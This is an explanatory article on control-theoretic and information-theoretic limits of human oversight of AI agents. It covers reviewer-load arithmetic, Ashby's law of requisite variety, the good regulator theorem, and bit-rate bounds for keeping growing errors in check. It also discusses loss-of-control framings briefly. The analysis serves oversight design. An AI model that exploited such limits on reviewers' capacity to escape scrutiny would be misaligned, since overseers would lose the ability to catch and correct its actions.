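# Control-theoretic models of how much AI activity humans can oversee

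## What does it mean to model human oversight as a control channel?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people remain responsible for what an AI system does, see enough of its behaviour to notice when something goes wrong, and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems, although the Act's wording leaves wide room for interpretation, according to *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025). AI agents have also raised the question of how much activity people can oversee. An agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task through many steps of its own, such as calling other programs, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A company can run hundreds of agents at once with only a handful of employees overseeing them.

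Control-theoretic models describe the people, the software and the connections between them as a control loop, like the one that a thermostat and heater form to keep a room warm. In these models, what the loop can hold steady depends on the information it carries, the responses available in it and the time each pass takes. The word "channel" comes from communication engineering and means any route that carries information from one place to another, such as a telephone wire or a person who reads reports and sends back orders.

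### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat in that order. Its simplest example is an office to be kept within two degrees of 20°C. A thermometer measures the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the target, and a heater acts. The heater affects the next reading, and this return of the result to the start of the loop is called feedback. The temperature is the essential variable, the quantity that has to stay within bounds. A cold front or an open door is a disturbance, something that would push the temperature out of bounds if nothing responded.

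Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the feedback rule as

u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)),

where y is the measured value at time t, r the target, K the strength of the response (the "gain") and u the correction. Suppose the gain is 2 kilowatts per degree. At 17°C the heater delivers 2 × (20 − 17) = 6 kilowatts, and at 19°C it delivers 2. A heater on a fixed timetable has no y in its rule. Its errors pile up unless the room happens to be stable by itself.

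For software agents instead of a room, the essential variables might be money lost, records damaged or hours of service interrupted. Disturbances include a misread instruction, a forged invoice and a fault in a program the agents rely on.

| Step | In the office | With software agents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Thermometer | Logs and alerts, which a reviewer reads | The alert never fires, leaves out the detail that matters, or describes an earlier state |
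| Deciding | Comparison with the target | A reviewer judges the case | Fatigue, haste, paralysis, or a wrong idea of how the agent works |
| Intervening | Heater | The reviewer gives an order and software carries it out | The order arrives late, reaches the wrong agent, or has no effect |

Deciding is the only step in this loop that humans do alone. They share sensing and intervention with software. For sensing, the software records what the agents do and selects which cases to escalate to a human. The loop can therefore fail even when the human reviewers make no mistakes, for example when the software doesn't escalate a harmful action and no reviewer sees it.

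Older technologies provide examples of each failure, and Chin and colleagues collect several of them. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the unreliable readings led to a complete loss of control of the aircraft. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the danger of seals failing in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure made the wrong decision and launched anyway. A doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic, but the infection can still worsen because the drug comes late. A system can also fail without any component breaking. If an assembly process is too complex for the person overseeing it, that person may freeze and do nothing. Chin and colleagues stress that anyone who had compared the task's demands with the person's abilities could have predicted this.

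Good decisions also depend on understanding. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that an overseer needs to know a system's inputs and outputs, its components, and how it reacts to different kinds of change. They treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement. Auditing an agent's logs achieves nothing if the auditor cannot tell from them what happened. Manheim and Homewood also warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, without allowing for that person's own judgement.

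### Five reviewers and 200 agents

A small example makes these quantities concrete. Its numbers are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no real workplace.

Five reviewers oversee 200 agents. Each agent takes 60 consequential actions an hour, so the agents together take 12,000. Software escalates one action in 100, which gives the reviewers 120 cases an hour, and each review takes two minutes. The oversight load, the reviewer time that incoming cases require, is 120 × 2 = 240 minutes in every hour. The oversight capacity, the reviewer time available, is 5 × 60 = 300 minutes, enough for 150 cases. Utilisation is the load divided by the capacity:

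ρ = (n × a × p × s) / (60 × m) = (200 × 60 × 0.01 × 2) / (60 × 5) = 0.8,

with n agents, a actions per agent per hour, a fraction p escalated, s minutes per review and m reviewers.

The example assumes that reviewers work without pause and that every review takes the same time. Even at a utilisation of 0.8, cases that arrive in bursts will have to wait, and the backlog grows without limit once utilisation reaches one. No human reviews the remaining 11,880 actions each hour. Giving each of the 12,000 actions a two-minute review would take 400 reviewers.

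### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Counting cases doesn't measure how much a reviewer learns from each one. The measures for that come from the engineer Claude Shannon. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) addresses how to reproduce at one point, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another, when noise may corrupt it on the way.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If eight faults are equally likely to have caused an alert, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one. Entropy is lower when some possibilities are more likely than others. If one action in 100 is faulty, the uncertainty about whether a given action is faulty is only about 0.08 bits, because "nothing wrong"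 is nearly always the right guess. Entropy doesn't depend on how serious a fault is, so this figure is the same for a misspelt name as for an emptied bank account.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If the text of the alert narrows the eight faults to two, uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the mutual information is 2 bits. A dashboard of figures unrelated to the fault provides 0 bits about it, however long someone studies the dashboard.

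Channel capacity is the most mutual information that a channel can deliver per use, or per second. If noise flips 11% of yes-or-no signals, the capacity is about half a bit per signal, compared with one bit when every signal arrives intact.

Why should a theory of messages bear on control? A correction that fits the disturbance has to contain information about the disturbance, and that information must have travelled to the person or device that makes the correction. Wang and colleagues express the consequence as a lower bound,

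H(output) ≥ H(E) − C,

where H(E) is the uncertainty that disturbances bring in over some period and C is what the channel can carry in the same period. If disturbances bring 3 bits a minute and the overseer's channel carries 1, at least 2 bits a minute of unwanted variation reach the outcome. A better decision rule cannot remove them. The bound in this form supposes that the supervised system absorbs none of the disturbances by itself, which is often too pessimistic: a thick-walled office needs less from its thermostat than a tent does.

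### Three different limits

An overseer may have too few different responses, receive too little information per unit of time, or respond too late. These limits have different remedies, which is a good reason to distinguish them, but discussions of oversight often don't. Chin and colleagues, for example, classify both a heater too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that takes hours to register a change as cases of insufficient variety.

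Oversight is limited by the range of responses available to the overseer. A reviewer who can only approve an action or shut the agent down has two. If an agent does useful work but keeps making one particular mistake, neither response fits, even if the reviewer understands the problem fully and in time. The reviewer needs a narrower control, such as withdrawing a single permission or capping a single kind of payment. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes this limit by relating the number of responses an overseer has to the number of disturbances that call for different ones. Only responses in actual use count. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do, as with a powerful heater set never to run at full strength.

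Oversight is limited by how much information reaches the reviewer per unit of time. A reviewer who sees only a one-line summary of each case has no basis for choosing among fifty finely graded controls. In the five-reviewer example, the filter restricts this flow by holding back 99 of every 100 actions, and the two minutes a person has to take in the rest restrict it further.

Delay is independent of both. A thousand-page weekly report contains far more information than a fire alarm, but it arrives too late to help with a fire. Hiring five more reviewers would double the number of cases the team can examine in an hour, but each review would still take two minutes. If a payment becomes final after 30 seconds, the verdict comes too late unless software holds the payment back. Those 30 seconds are the payment's reversibility window, the time within which an action can still be undone without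 added harm.

Late corrections can also create new errors. Suppose a room is one degree too warm and the controller corrects for the full error it measures at each step. With a current reading, the error is gone after one step. With a reading one step old, the error follows e(t+1) = e(t) − e(t−1), so an error that starts at 1, 1 continues 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating. The readings are accurate and the heating and cooling are strong enough, but the room swings between too warm and too cold only because each correction responds to an earlier temperature.

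When machines move too quickly for humans to respond, engineers design them to work without human intervention. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injection pumps, whose designers set the permitted limits in advance and build them into the mechanism. This works because the designers can formally describe every situation in which the limits have to hold. Nobody can yet write such a description for a general-purpose agent whose surroundings and range of action keep changing.

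### From cybernetics to AI agents

In 1948, the year of Shannon's paper, the mathematician Norbert Wiener brought control and communication together in a field he called cybernetics, which centred on feedback in both animals and machines. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the field much of the vocabulary used above, including disturbances and essential variables. He also tied it to Shannon's theory, concluding that a regulator's capacity as a communication channel limits how much it can regulate. By 1960, when Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*, the subject had widened from mechanisms to their consequences for society.

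The idea of the human as a supervisor came from robotics. In the 1960s, engineers wanted to operate mechanical arms in space from the ground, but signal delays made direct steering clumsy. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague William Ferrell proposed in 1967 that a computer beside the arm should run the fast control loop, while the human sent occasional instructions and read the reports that came back. Delay then slows the rate at which the human can assign tasks but no longer disrupts the arm's movement. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places this "supervisory control" at the opposite end of a spectrum from direct control, in which the user controls every motion without automated help. Supervisory control requires substantial intelligence in the robot. It also changes the human's job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed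 out in 1983 that the operator is left with tiring hours of monitoring and with rare, crucial interventions that require skills weakened by lack of use.

Researchers who apply this framework to AI disagree somewhat about what counts as oversight. Salgado-Criado defines it as control of the control system, a function that watches the whole loop from outside and can withdraw or change the controller. By that definition the five reviewers are not overseers, because a person who settles flagged cases is part of the controller. Manheim and Homewood instead define control as action taken before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight as work done after the event or at the level of policy and governance. However, they also count it as oversight when software alerts a person to an anomaly, and they class the person's intervention as control. The arithmetic of reviewer hours is the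 same under either scheme, and "overseer" in the ordinary, broader sense covers anyone responsible for keeping an AI-run system within acceptable bounds.

Work from 2026 extends the framework in two directions. Wang and colleagues apply it to the agent itself, treating the language model as the regulator and the results of its actions as feedback. A fast inner loop keeps the agent on its task, and a slower outer loop revises the goal when the inner loop keeps failing, escalating to a human if necessary. Chin and colleagues apply the framework to society. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. This view is similar to ideas in the literature on gradual disempowerment.

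These arguments are conceptual and include no measurements of how many agents a person can supervise. The nearest thing to field evidence is Salgado-Criado's interviews with ten executives in Spain in spring 2023. The executives used "oversight" to mean anything from making the decisions themselves to handling exceptions, and none reported an AI system overseen only by another digital agent. Their systems set fares, forecast demand and assessed bank risks, and none of the executives was responsible for a fleet of autonomous agents.

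## What does the law of requisite variety say about an overseer?

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different responses that an overseer needs. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) derives it from a game in which player D picks a disturbance, and player R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a response. A table gives the outcome of every pair. The law is a theorem about how such tables can be filled in, so, as Ashby pointed out, no new machine or material could overturn it. Most of the trouble in applying the law to AI agents comes from the separate question of whether a particular table describes a real workplace.

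### The counting bound

Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop, and a fault makes it order between one and six pallets too many. The overseer sees the surplus before the order ships and can cancel one, three or five pallets. The entries below give the pallets left over, with a minus sign for a shortage.

| Surplus ordered | Cancel 1 | Cancel 3 | Cancel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | −2 | −4 |
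| 2 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | **0** | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | **0** |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | **1** |

An overseer who always cancels one pallet gets six different outcomes, one for each fault. The bold entries show a plan that uses all three responses and leaves only two outcomes, a surplus of zero or one.

No plan can reduce the outcomes to one. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so with three columns it can serve for at most three rows. Six rows therefore need at least two outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c different outcomes remain. If V stands for variety measured as a base-2 logarithm, and E for the outcome, the division becomes a subtraction:

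V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Here log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit, which is the variety of two outcomes.

If the shop can tolerate one extra pallet, both remaining outcomes are acceptable and three responses are enough. Two responses would be too few because they leave at least three outcomes. The overseer needs at least as many responses as the number of disturbances divided by the number of acceptable outcomes.

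Having that many responses doesn't guarantee success. If the overseer could cancel one, two or three pallets, the outcomes would still be reduced to two, zero or three pallets left in the way, but a fault of six pallets would always leave at least three. The overseer has as many responses as before but fails because they are the wrong ones. Ashby gives a table with five disturbances and four responses in which R can always force outcome *a* but can never produce outcome *c*.

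### The entropy form

Counting treats every disturbance alike, although some are much more common than others. Ashby therefore proved the law again with entropies. The premise becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R is the same whichever of them comes first:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

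By the premise, putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right side larger. Replacing H(E|R) by H(E) can only make it larger again, because knowing the response never adds to the average uncertainty about the outcome. So H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)] = H(D) − I(D;R).

The bracketed term is the mutual information between disturbance and response. If a fixed rule determines the response from the disturbance, as in the bold plan, then H(R|D) is zero and the bound becomes H(D) − H(R), the same subtraction as before. With six equally likely faults, the bound is again 1 bit.

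The entropy form also covers overseers who use many responses badly. If an overseer picks one of the three cancellations by rolling a die, the responses have 1.58 bits of variety but contain no information about the fault, so I(D;R) is zero and the outcome still has at least the full 2.58 bits of entropy. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later derived a related bound for feedback control.

### Buffering

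Both proofs assume that, under a fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Ashby made this assumption deliberately, to exclude tables that make R's game too easy. Many real systems violate it because they absorb some disturbances without help.

Suppose the supplier ships only in pairs of pallets and rounds an odd surplus up. Faults of one and two pallets then have the same effect, as do three and four, and five and six. An overseer who can cancel two, four or six pallets now removes the surplus every time, with the same number of responses as before. If each outcome appears up to k times in a column, the bound weakens to

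V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − log₂ k,

and with k = 2 it gives 2.58 − 1.58 − 1 = 0. The entropy form loses a similar term, which Ashby writes as K. This absorption is called buffering. Ashby's examples of passive protection include the tortoise's shell and the human skull, which reduce a great many different blows to almost nothing. At the other extreme is the fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust and parry it. An AI agent's surroundings can contain shells too. If a payment system rejects any invoice number it has already paid, a thousand ways of paying twice all end in the same harmless refusal, and no reviewer has to tell them apart.

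In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn warn that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, doesn't hold in general. That version leaves out buffering. Their example is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poisons. It has only two actions, moving at random more quickly or more slowly, but it usually copes with a complicated environment.

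In Ashby's game, the regulator R sees the disturbance before the outcome occurs, but a thermostat responds to a cold draught only after the temperature falls. Ashby showed that a regulator that works from errors in this way can never be perfect, because the steadier it holds the outcome, the less the outcome reveals about the disturbance. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast this with a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The cow's skin senses the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. A reviewer who inspects payments before they go out can act early, as the cow does, while one who learns of bad payments from angry suppliers can react only after the error, like the thermostat. Working from errors can still be good enough if small errors give warning of large ones.

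### Which disturbances count?

The D in the law is a set of disturbances, and only differences that call for different responses increase the number of responses the overseer needs. If one response keeps a thousand disturbances within bounds, the overseer can treat them as one. The total number of states a system can be in doesn't enter the calculation. For example, a heater with an on-off switch keeps an office warm even though the air has an astronomical number of molecular states.

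Wang and colleagues state the law as a theorem that complete control of an environment requires the regulator to have at least as much variety as the environment has distinguishable states. That may be right if "complete control" means the power to put the environment into any exact state at will. But the condition is too strong for keeping a few essential variables within bounds, since an office heater can regulate temperature with fewer states than its environment has.

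Ashby argued that large systems such as economies and brains are hard to regulate because they usually come with more varied disturbances, not because of their size itself. A regulator of fixed capacity then faces an absolute limit on what it can control, however it rearranges itself internally. An ecologist, for example, might have to choose between controlling outbreaks of a disease and controlling its spread. Ashby also applied the law to Hitler's rule over Germany and concluded that Hitler's power of regulation amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he added that this would have to be tested in future.

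He also pointed out that regulation becomes easier when the disturbances turn out to be less varied than they look. For example, a water bath might be disturbed each minute by a draught, sunshine or a cold object. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, and full regulation requires at least as many sequences of responses. A device with three rules, one for each type of event, can produce them all. The person responsible for the bath can either respond to every event in person or build the device once and leave it to run.

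An overseer's possible responses can grow as fast as the agents' possible states, so the combinatorial number of states does not by itself show that human oversight of AI must fail, as is commonly argued. Suppose each of 200 agents is at any moment either working properly or suffering from one of three faults. Together they have 4²⁰⁰ possible states, about 10¹²⁰. An overseer who can leave each agent alone or apply one of three remedies also has 4²⁰⁰ possible combinations of responses, and if each agent's remedy depends only on its own fault, a list with four entries covers them all. In bits, the agents' variety is 2 × 200 = 400, which grows in proportion to the number of agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty at any moment, independently of the others, and the three faults are equally common, the entropy is about 19 bits.

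Agents are harder to oversee when they affect one another. Two hundred agents form 19,900 pairs, and if each pair could clash independently of the rest and each clash needed its own remedy, the clashes would add up to 19,900 bits of variety. If every possible group of agents could fail in its own way, the number of bits would grow exponentially with the number of agents. These assumptions about how agents interact need evidence from actual systems. A multi-scale version of Ashby's law covers disturbances that involve many parts at once.

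The combinatorial argument also makes the overseer's problem seem more unusual than it is, because a load that grows only in proportion to the number of agents is enough to overwhelm a person who works at a constant speed. At the same rate of escalation, the five reviewers overseeing 200 agents would have too many cases if there were 260 agents, even if every case were of a familiar kind.

### The inequality in the CASE framework

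Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for how companies should govern AI agents, put the combinatorial argument in mathematical form. They write that oversight capacity must satisfy

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent behaviour that requires regulation and H(O) the variety of the oversight system. Since agents' variety grows combinatorially and human cognitive variety is fixed, they conclude, unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

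The conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), because every overseer satisfies it. The right side is, by definition, the mutual information I(A;O), which also equals H(O) − H(O|A) because mutual information is symmetric. Since H(O|A) is never negative, the right side can never exceed H(O). For example, a reviewer who approves everything without looking has zero entropy. These decisions are independent of the agents' behaviour, so if that behaviour has 400 bits of entropy, H(A|O) is also 400 bits, and the reviewer satisfies the inequality because 0 ≥ 400 − 400. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin also satisfies it, because H(O) is 1 bit and the right side is still 0.

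A version that could fail would have to mention the outcome. Let D be the disturbances that need different responses, R the overseer's responses, K the buffering in bits, and h the most entropy that the essential variables can have while staying acceptable. Ashby's bound then requires

I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − K − h.

For the shop, with no buffering and a tolerance of two equally likely outcomes, the condition is I(D;R) ≥ 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits. The bold plan meets it exactly, and the reviewer who approves everything fails it. To apply the condition to a real fleet of agents, someone would have to specify which quantities matter, how far each may vary, which faults need different responses, how often those faults occur, and what the surrounding software absorbs. The condition would still be necessary but not sufficient, because an outcome can be perfectly steady and still be bad.

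Telukunta and colleagues give another condition, V_human × G ≥ V_agents, in which G is the gain from tools such as automated triage and summaries. The idea comes from the management theorist Stafford Beer, who wrote about amplifying a manager's variety and reducing the variety of what is managed. Some overseers would fail this condition, but which ones depends on how V is measured. If a reviewer has four responses and the gain is ten, the product is 40 when V is a number of options, but when V is measured in bits, two bits become 20, which is about a million options. The condition is also far stricter than Ashby's law if V_agents includes every distinguishable behaviour.

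Telukunta and colleagues may still be right that people without tools cannot keep up with a growing fleet of agents. Their better argument is that automated deployment can add agents faster than an organisation adds capacity to oversee them.

### Intrinsic and effective variety

Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do, its intrinsic variety, and what it will do, its effective variety, and they take Ashby's law to concern effective variety. A reviewer's screen may offer twelve controls, an intrinsic variety of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. If the reviewer presses "approve" in every case, from habit or because the manager complains about delays, the effective variety is zero.

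In the entropy form of the law, a reviewer's actions reduce variation in the outcome only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance, as measured by I(D;R). A reviewer could use all twelve controls and still reduce that variation very little if the choice of control had little to do with the problem. This suggests that an audit of oversight could compare what reviewers did with what was wrong in each case, which would reveal much more than a list of their formal powers.

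Chin and colleagues observe that rules enforcing alignment between a system and its parts usually reduce the parts' effective variety. A delivery company rarely gives its drivers unlimited discretion, because the freedom that helps them deal with surprises also lets them act against the company's goals. The same trade-off applies to AI agents, which both cause disturbances and deal with them. If a shop limits its ordering agent to five approved suppliers, it prevents some bad orders, but when all five are out of stock, the agent has no response left and must escalate to a person. Tighter rules can therefore leave overseers with fewer bad actions to catch but more escalations to handle.

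### Does an overseer need a model?

In their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby considered not only how many responses a regulator needs but also what its internal structure must be. They concluded that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", which became a slogan of cybernetics. Writers on AI oversight still rely on it. Chin and colleagues cite it when arguing that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, and Telukunta and colleagues when arguing that an oversight system must contain a model of the agents.

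The theorem behind the slogan, usually called the good regulator theorem, is much weaker. Conant and Ashby assume that the system's states S occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses a response R, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and a table gives the outcome Z for each state and response. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy H(Z).

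Suppose the overseer in the shop sometimes responds to a surplus of three pallets by cancelling three, leaving zero, and sometimes by cancelling one, leaving two. If the overseer always chose the response that leads to whichever of these outcomes is more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly distributed and their entropy would fall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It may mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator gives one response to each state. Its behaviour is a mapping h from S to R, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

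The bold plan in the shop is such a mapping. It is a coarse model because it gives surpluses of one and two the same response. A mapping that gives every state the same response would also qualify. The theorem assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state, and it doesn't concern memory, prediction or understanding. It measures success by low outcome entropy, which is odd because an overseer would get a perfect score of zero if every order arrived exactly 40 pallets over.

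Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but wrote that all of these are unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't quite show what its title claims. The online essay *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial, and distinguishes it from the interesting conclusion that acting optimally requires a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the theorem depends on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

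Attempts to repair the good regulator theorem have changed its assumptions or the meaning of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, considers a regulator that has only partial evidence about the system, which is closer to the position of a reviewer reading a log. He also replaces the goal of minimising entropy with that of maximising expected utility, so that it matters whether an outcome is good. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this approach to outcomes that are partly random. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) drops the probabilities and treats the world and the regulator as two interacting deterministic computer programs. It compares its result with the internal model principle from 1970s control theory, which holds that a controller can regulate perfectly against a whole class of signals only if it contains a copy of the process that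 generates them. This principle is closer to the slogan, but Virgo and colleagues note that such generalisations often need strong assumptions.

Virgo and colleagues' own repair of the good regulator theorem needs very few assumptions. The good set contains the conditions that the regulator should maintain, such as a room temperature between 19°C and 25°C. An agent counts as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay in the good set forever. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as it senses more. The observer supplies this interpretation, and another observer might supply a different one. The beliefs may also be trivial, so the theorem covers simple machines that regulate with no apparent model.

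How much an overseer needs a model depends on the responses available. If restoring last night's backup safely repairs every fault that an agent can cause, the overseer only has to know that something went wrong, and could even restore the backup every morning without checking. But an overseer who must choose among fifty narrow remedies has to tell apart the faults that need different remedies.

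## How much information must an overseer receive to keep a system within bounds?

How many bits an overseer needs to choose the right remedy depends on how well the system recovers by itself and how fast its errors grow. The Touchette-Lloyd theorem gives the minimum for a single correction, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum when errors keep growing while the overseer works.

### A single correction

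Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that act without looking. Engineers call these closed-loop and open-loop control. The system starts in an uncertain state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends in a state X′. The controller's task is to reduce entropy, so that the final state is less uncertain than the initial one. The theorem is

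H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy removed. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, and ΔH_blind is the most entropy any action could remove from the most favorable starting conditions if it were chosen without observing the state. Each observed bit can raise that maximum by at most one bit.

Their smallest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, so it has one bit of entropy. The controller can only leave the switch alone or flip it. If it doesn't observe the switch, it can't reduce the entropy, because either position is still equally likely after a flip, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that observes the switch can flip it only when it is at 1. The switch then always ends at 0, so observing one bit has removed one bit of entropy.

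Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, add a sensor that sometimes misreads the switch. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time and the controller follows it, the switch ends in the wrong position 11% of the time. The controller gathers about half a bit of information from the sensor and reduces the switch's entropy by the same amount, from one bit to about half a bit.

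The theorem sets an upper limit on how well a controller can do, but a controller can do much worse. If the switch starts in the wrong position only 1% of the time, the same sensor provides about 0.02 bits. A controller that follows every reading then raises the share of wrong positions from 1% to 11%, and the entropy from 0.08 bits to 0.5. When the sensor reports a fault, the chance that the switch is actually wrong is only about 8%, so the controller would do better to leave it alone. Similarly, a reviewer who reverses every flagged action can do more harm than the agents if faults are rare and the flags unreliable.

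The proof is short. Take all the cases in which the controller chooses one particular action c. Within that group it does the same thing every time, exactly as a controller that never looked would, so it removes at most ΔH_blind from the uncertainty in the group. Averaging over all actions gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.

Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C). The entropy removed is therefore at most ΔH_blind plus the mutual information between X and C, H(X) − H(X|C).

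### What the system does without being watched

Leaving the switch alone and flipping it never send two different states to the same one, so neither action helps the blind controller. Other actions do send many states to the same one. Suppose a fault can scramble an agent's five on-off settings into any of 32 equally likely combinations, or 5 bits. A button that restores all five defaults removes all 5 bits without the overseer knowing what the settings were. If the button restores only three settings, the overseer must observe at least 2 bits to repair the rest. The term ΔH_blind plays a similar role to buffering in Ashby's law. If a system is built to return to safe states, the overseer needs to observe fewer bits, and sometimes none, to control it.

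*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, shows why the phrase "whatever starting conditions suit it best" is necessary, using the example of a lock with 32 states, one of them safe. If the overseer enters the code that matches the current state, the lock moves to the safe state. Any other code sends it at random to one of the 31 unsafe states. Suppose the lock is equally likely to be in either of two states. An overseer who knows which one can always make the lock safe, which removes 1 bit of entropy. An overseer who guesses between the two is right only half the time, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5.

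The correct value of ΔH_blind is zero, which an overseer achieves when the lock's state is already certain. If ΔH_blind instead stood for guessing from this particular start, it would be about −2.5, and the theorem would wrongly imply that one observed bit could not prevent the entropy from rising. In this example, knowing one bit improves the entropy reduction by 3.5 bits compared with guessing. When a wrong intervention does damage, an observation can improve the result by far more than its size in bits.

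The theorem covers one round of observing and acting. When a controller acts repeatedly, its observations may overlap. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) reports that only new information reduces entropy further. The total is therefore the sum, over all rounds, of the mutual information between the state and that round's action, given all earlier actions. For example, a reviewer who has read an agent's log may learn nothing new from a summary of it, even if the summary contains plenty of information about the agent.

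### Errors that grow

Some errors grow if left uncorrected. To test their theorem about how much information control requires, Touchette and Lloyd used the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. At one setting, small differences grow by a factor of about 1.5 per step. To keep the sequence within a narrow interval, the controller has to locate it within an interval 1.5 times narrower, which takes about 0.6 bits per step. In simulations of about 10,000 sequences, the controller never did better than the theorem allows. It came close to the limit with a coarse but otherwise accurate sensor, and less close with a randomly noisy one.

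The data-rate theorem gives a general answer for linear systems, in which an error's growth is proportional to its size. For a single error x,

x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where λ is the growth factor per step, u the correction and w a fresh disturbance. When many errors influence one another, engineers analyse them as combinations called modes, each with its own growth factor. (These factors are the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how the errors influence one another.) A mode is unstable if |λ| is greater than one, because it then grows unless someone corrects it. An overseer can keep the system within bounds only if the channel carries at least

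R ≥ Σ log₂|λᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum covers the unstable modes. Modes that shrink by themselves need almost no information, as *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) points out. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the earliest versions of the theorem to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul.

The proof compares volumes. Suppose the overseer knows only that the unstable modes lie somewhere in a region of volume V. After one step, the region's volume has grown to V times the product of the growth factors |λᵢ|. A correction moves the region but doesn't shrink it. Only information can shrink it, and R bits can divide it into at most 2ᴿ pieces, so each bit at best halves the volume. For the uncertainty not to grow from step to step, 2ᴿ must be at least the product of the growth factors, and taking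 logarithms gives the theorem. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) applies the same comparison to longer periods, where two to the power of the number of bits received must be at least the expanded volume divided by the permitted volume.

The overseer may need little detail. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which an error grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and a fresh disturbance adds or subtracts up to 0.5. The overseer learns only whether the error is positive, and subtracts 1.5 if it is or adds 1.5 if it isn't. Growth and disturbance turn a positive error of up to 2 into one between −0.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1.5 brings it back to between −2 and 2. Negative errors work the same way. An error that starts in this range therefore stays there, even though the overseer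 receives only one bit per step.

### A thousand errors

Suppose 1,000 independent errors each double every minute, so an uncorrected error of £1 becomes £1,024 after ten minutes. Each error has λ = 2, so an overseer needs log₂ 2 = 1 bit a minute to keep it within bounds. For all 1,000 errors, the overseer needs 1,000 bits a minute, or about 17 bits a second, which is more than the roughly 10 bits a second that one estimate gives for human thought and action.

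In practice the overseer needs slightly more, because new disturbances keep arriving. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest sufficient number of possible messages at each step is the whole-number part of the growth factor λ, plus one. Two possible messages, such as "positive" and "negative", are enough when λ is 1.9, but the overseer needs three when λ is exactly 2.

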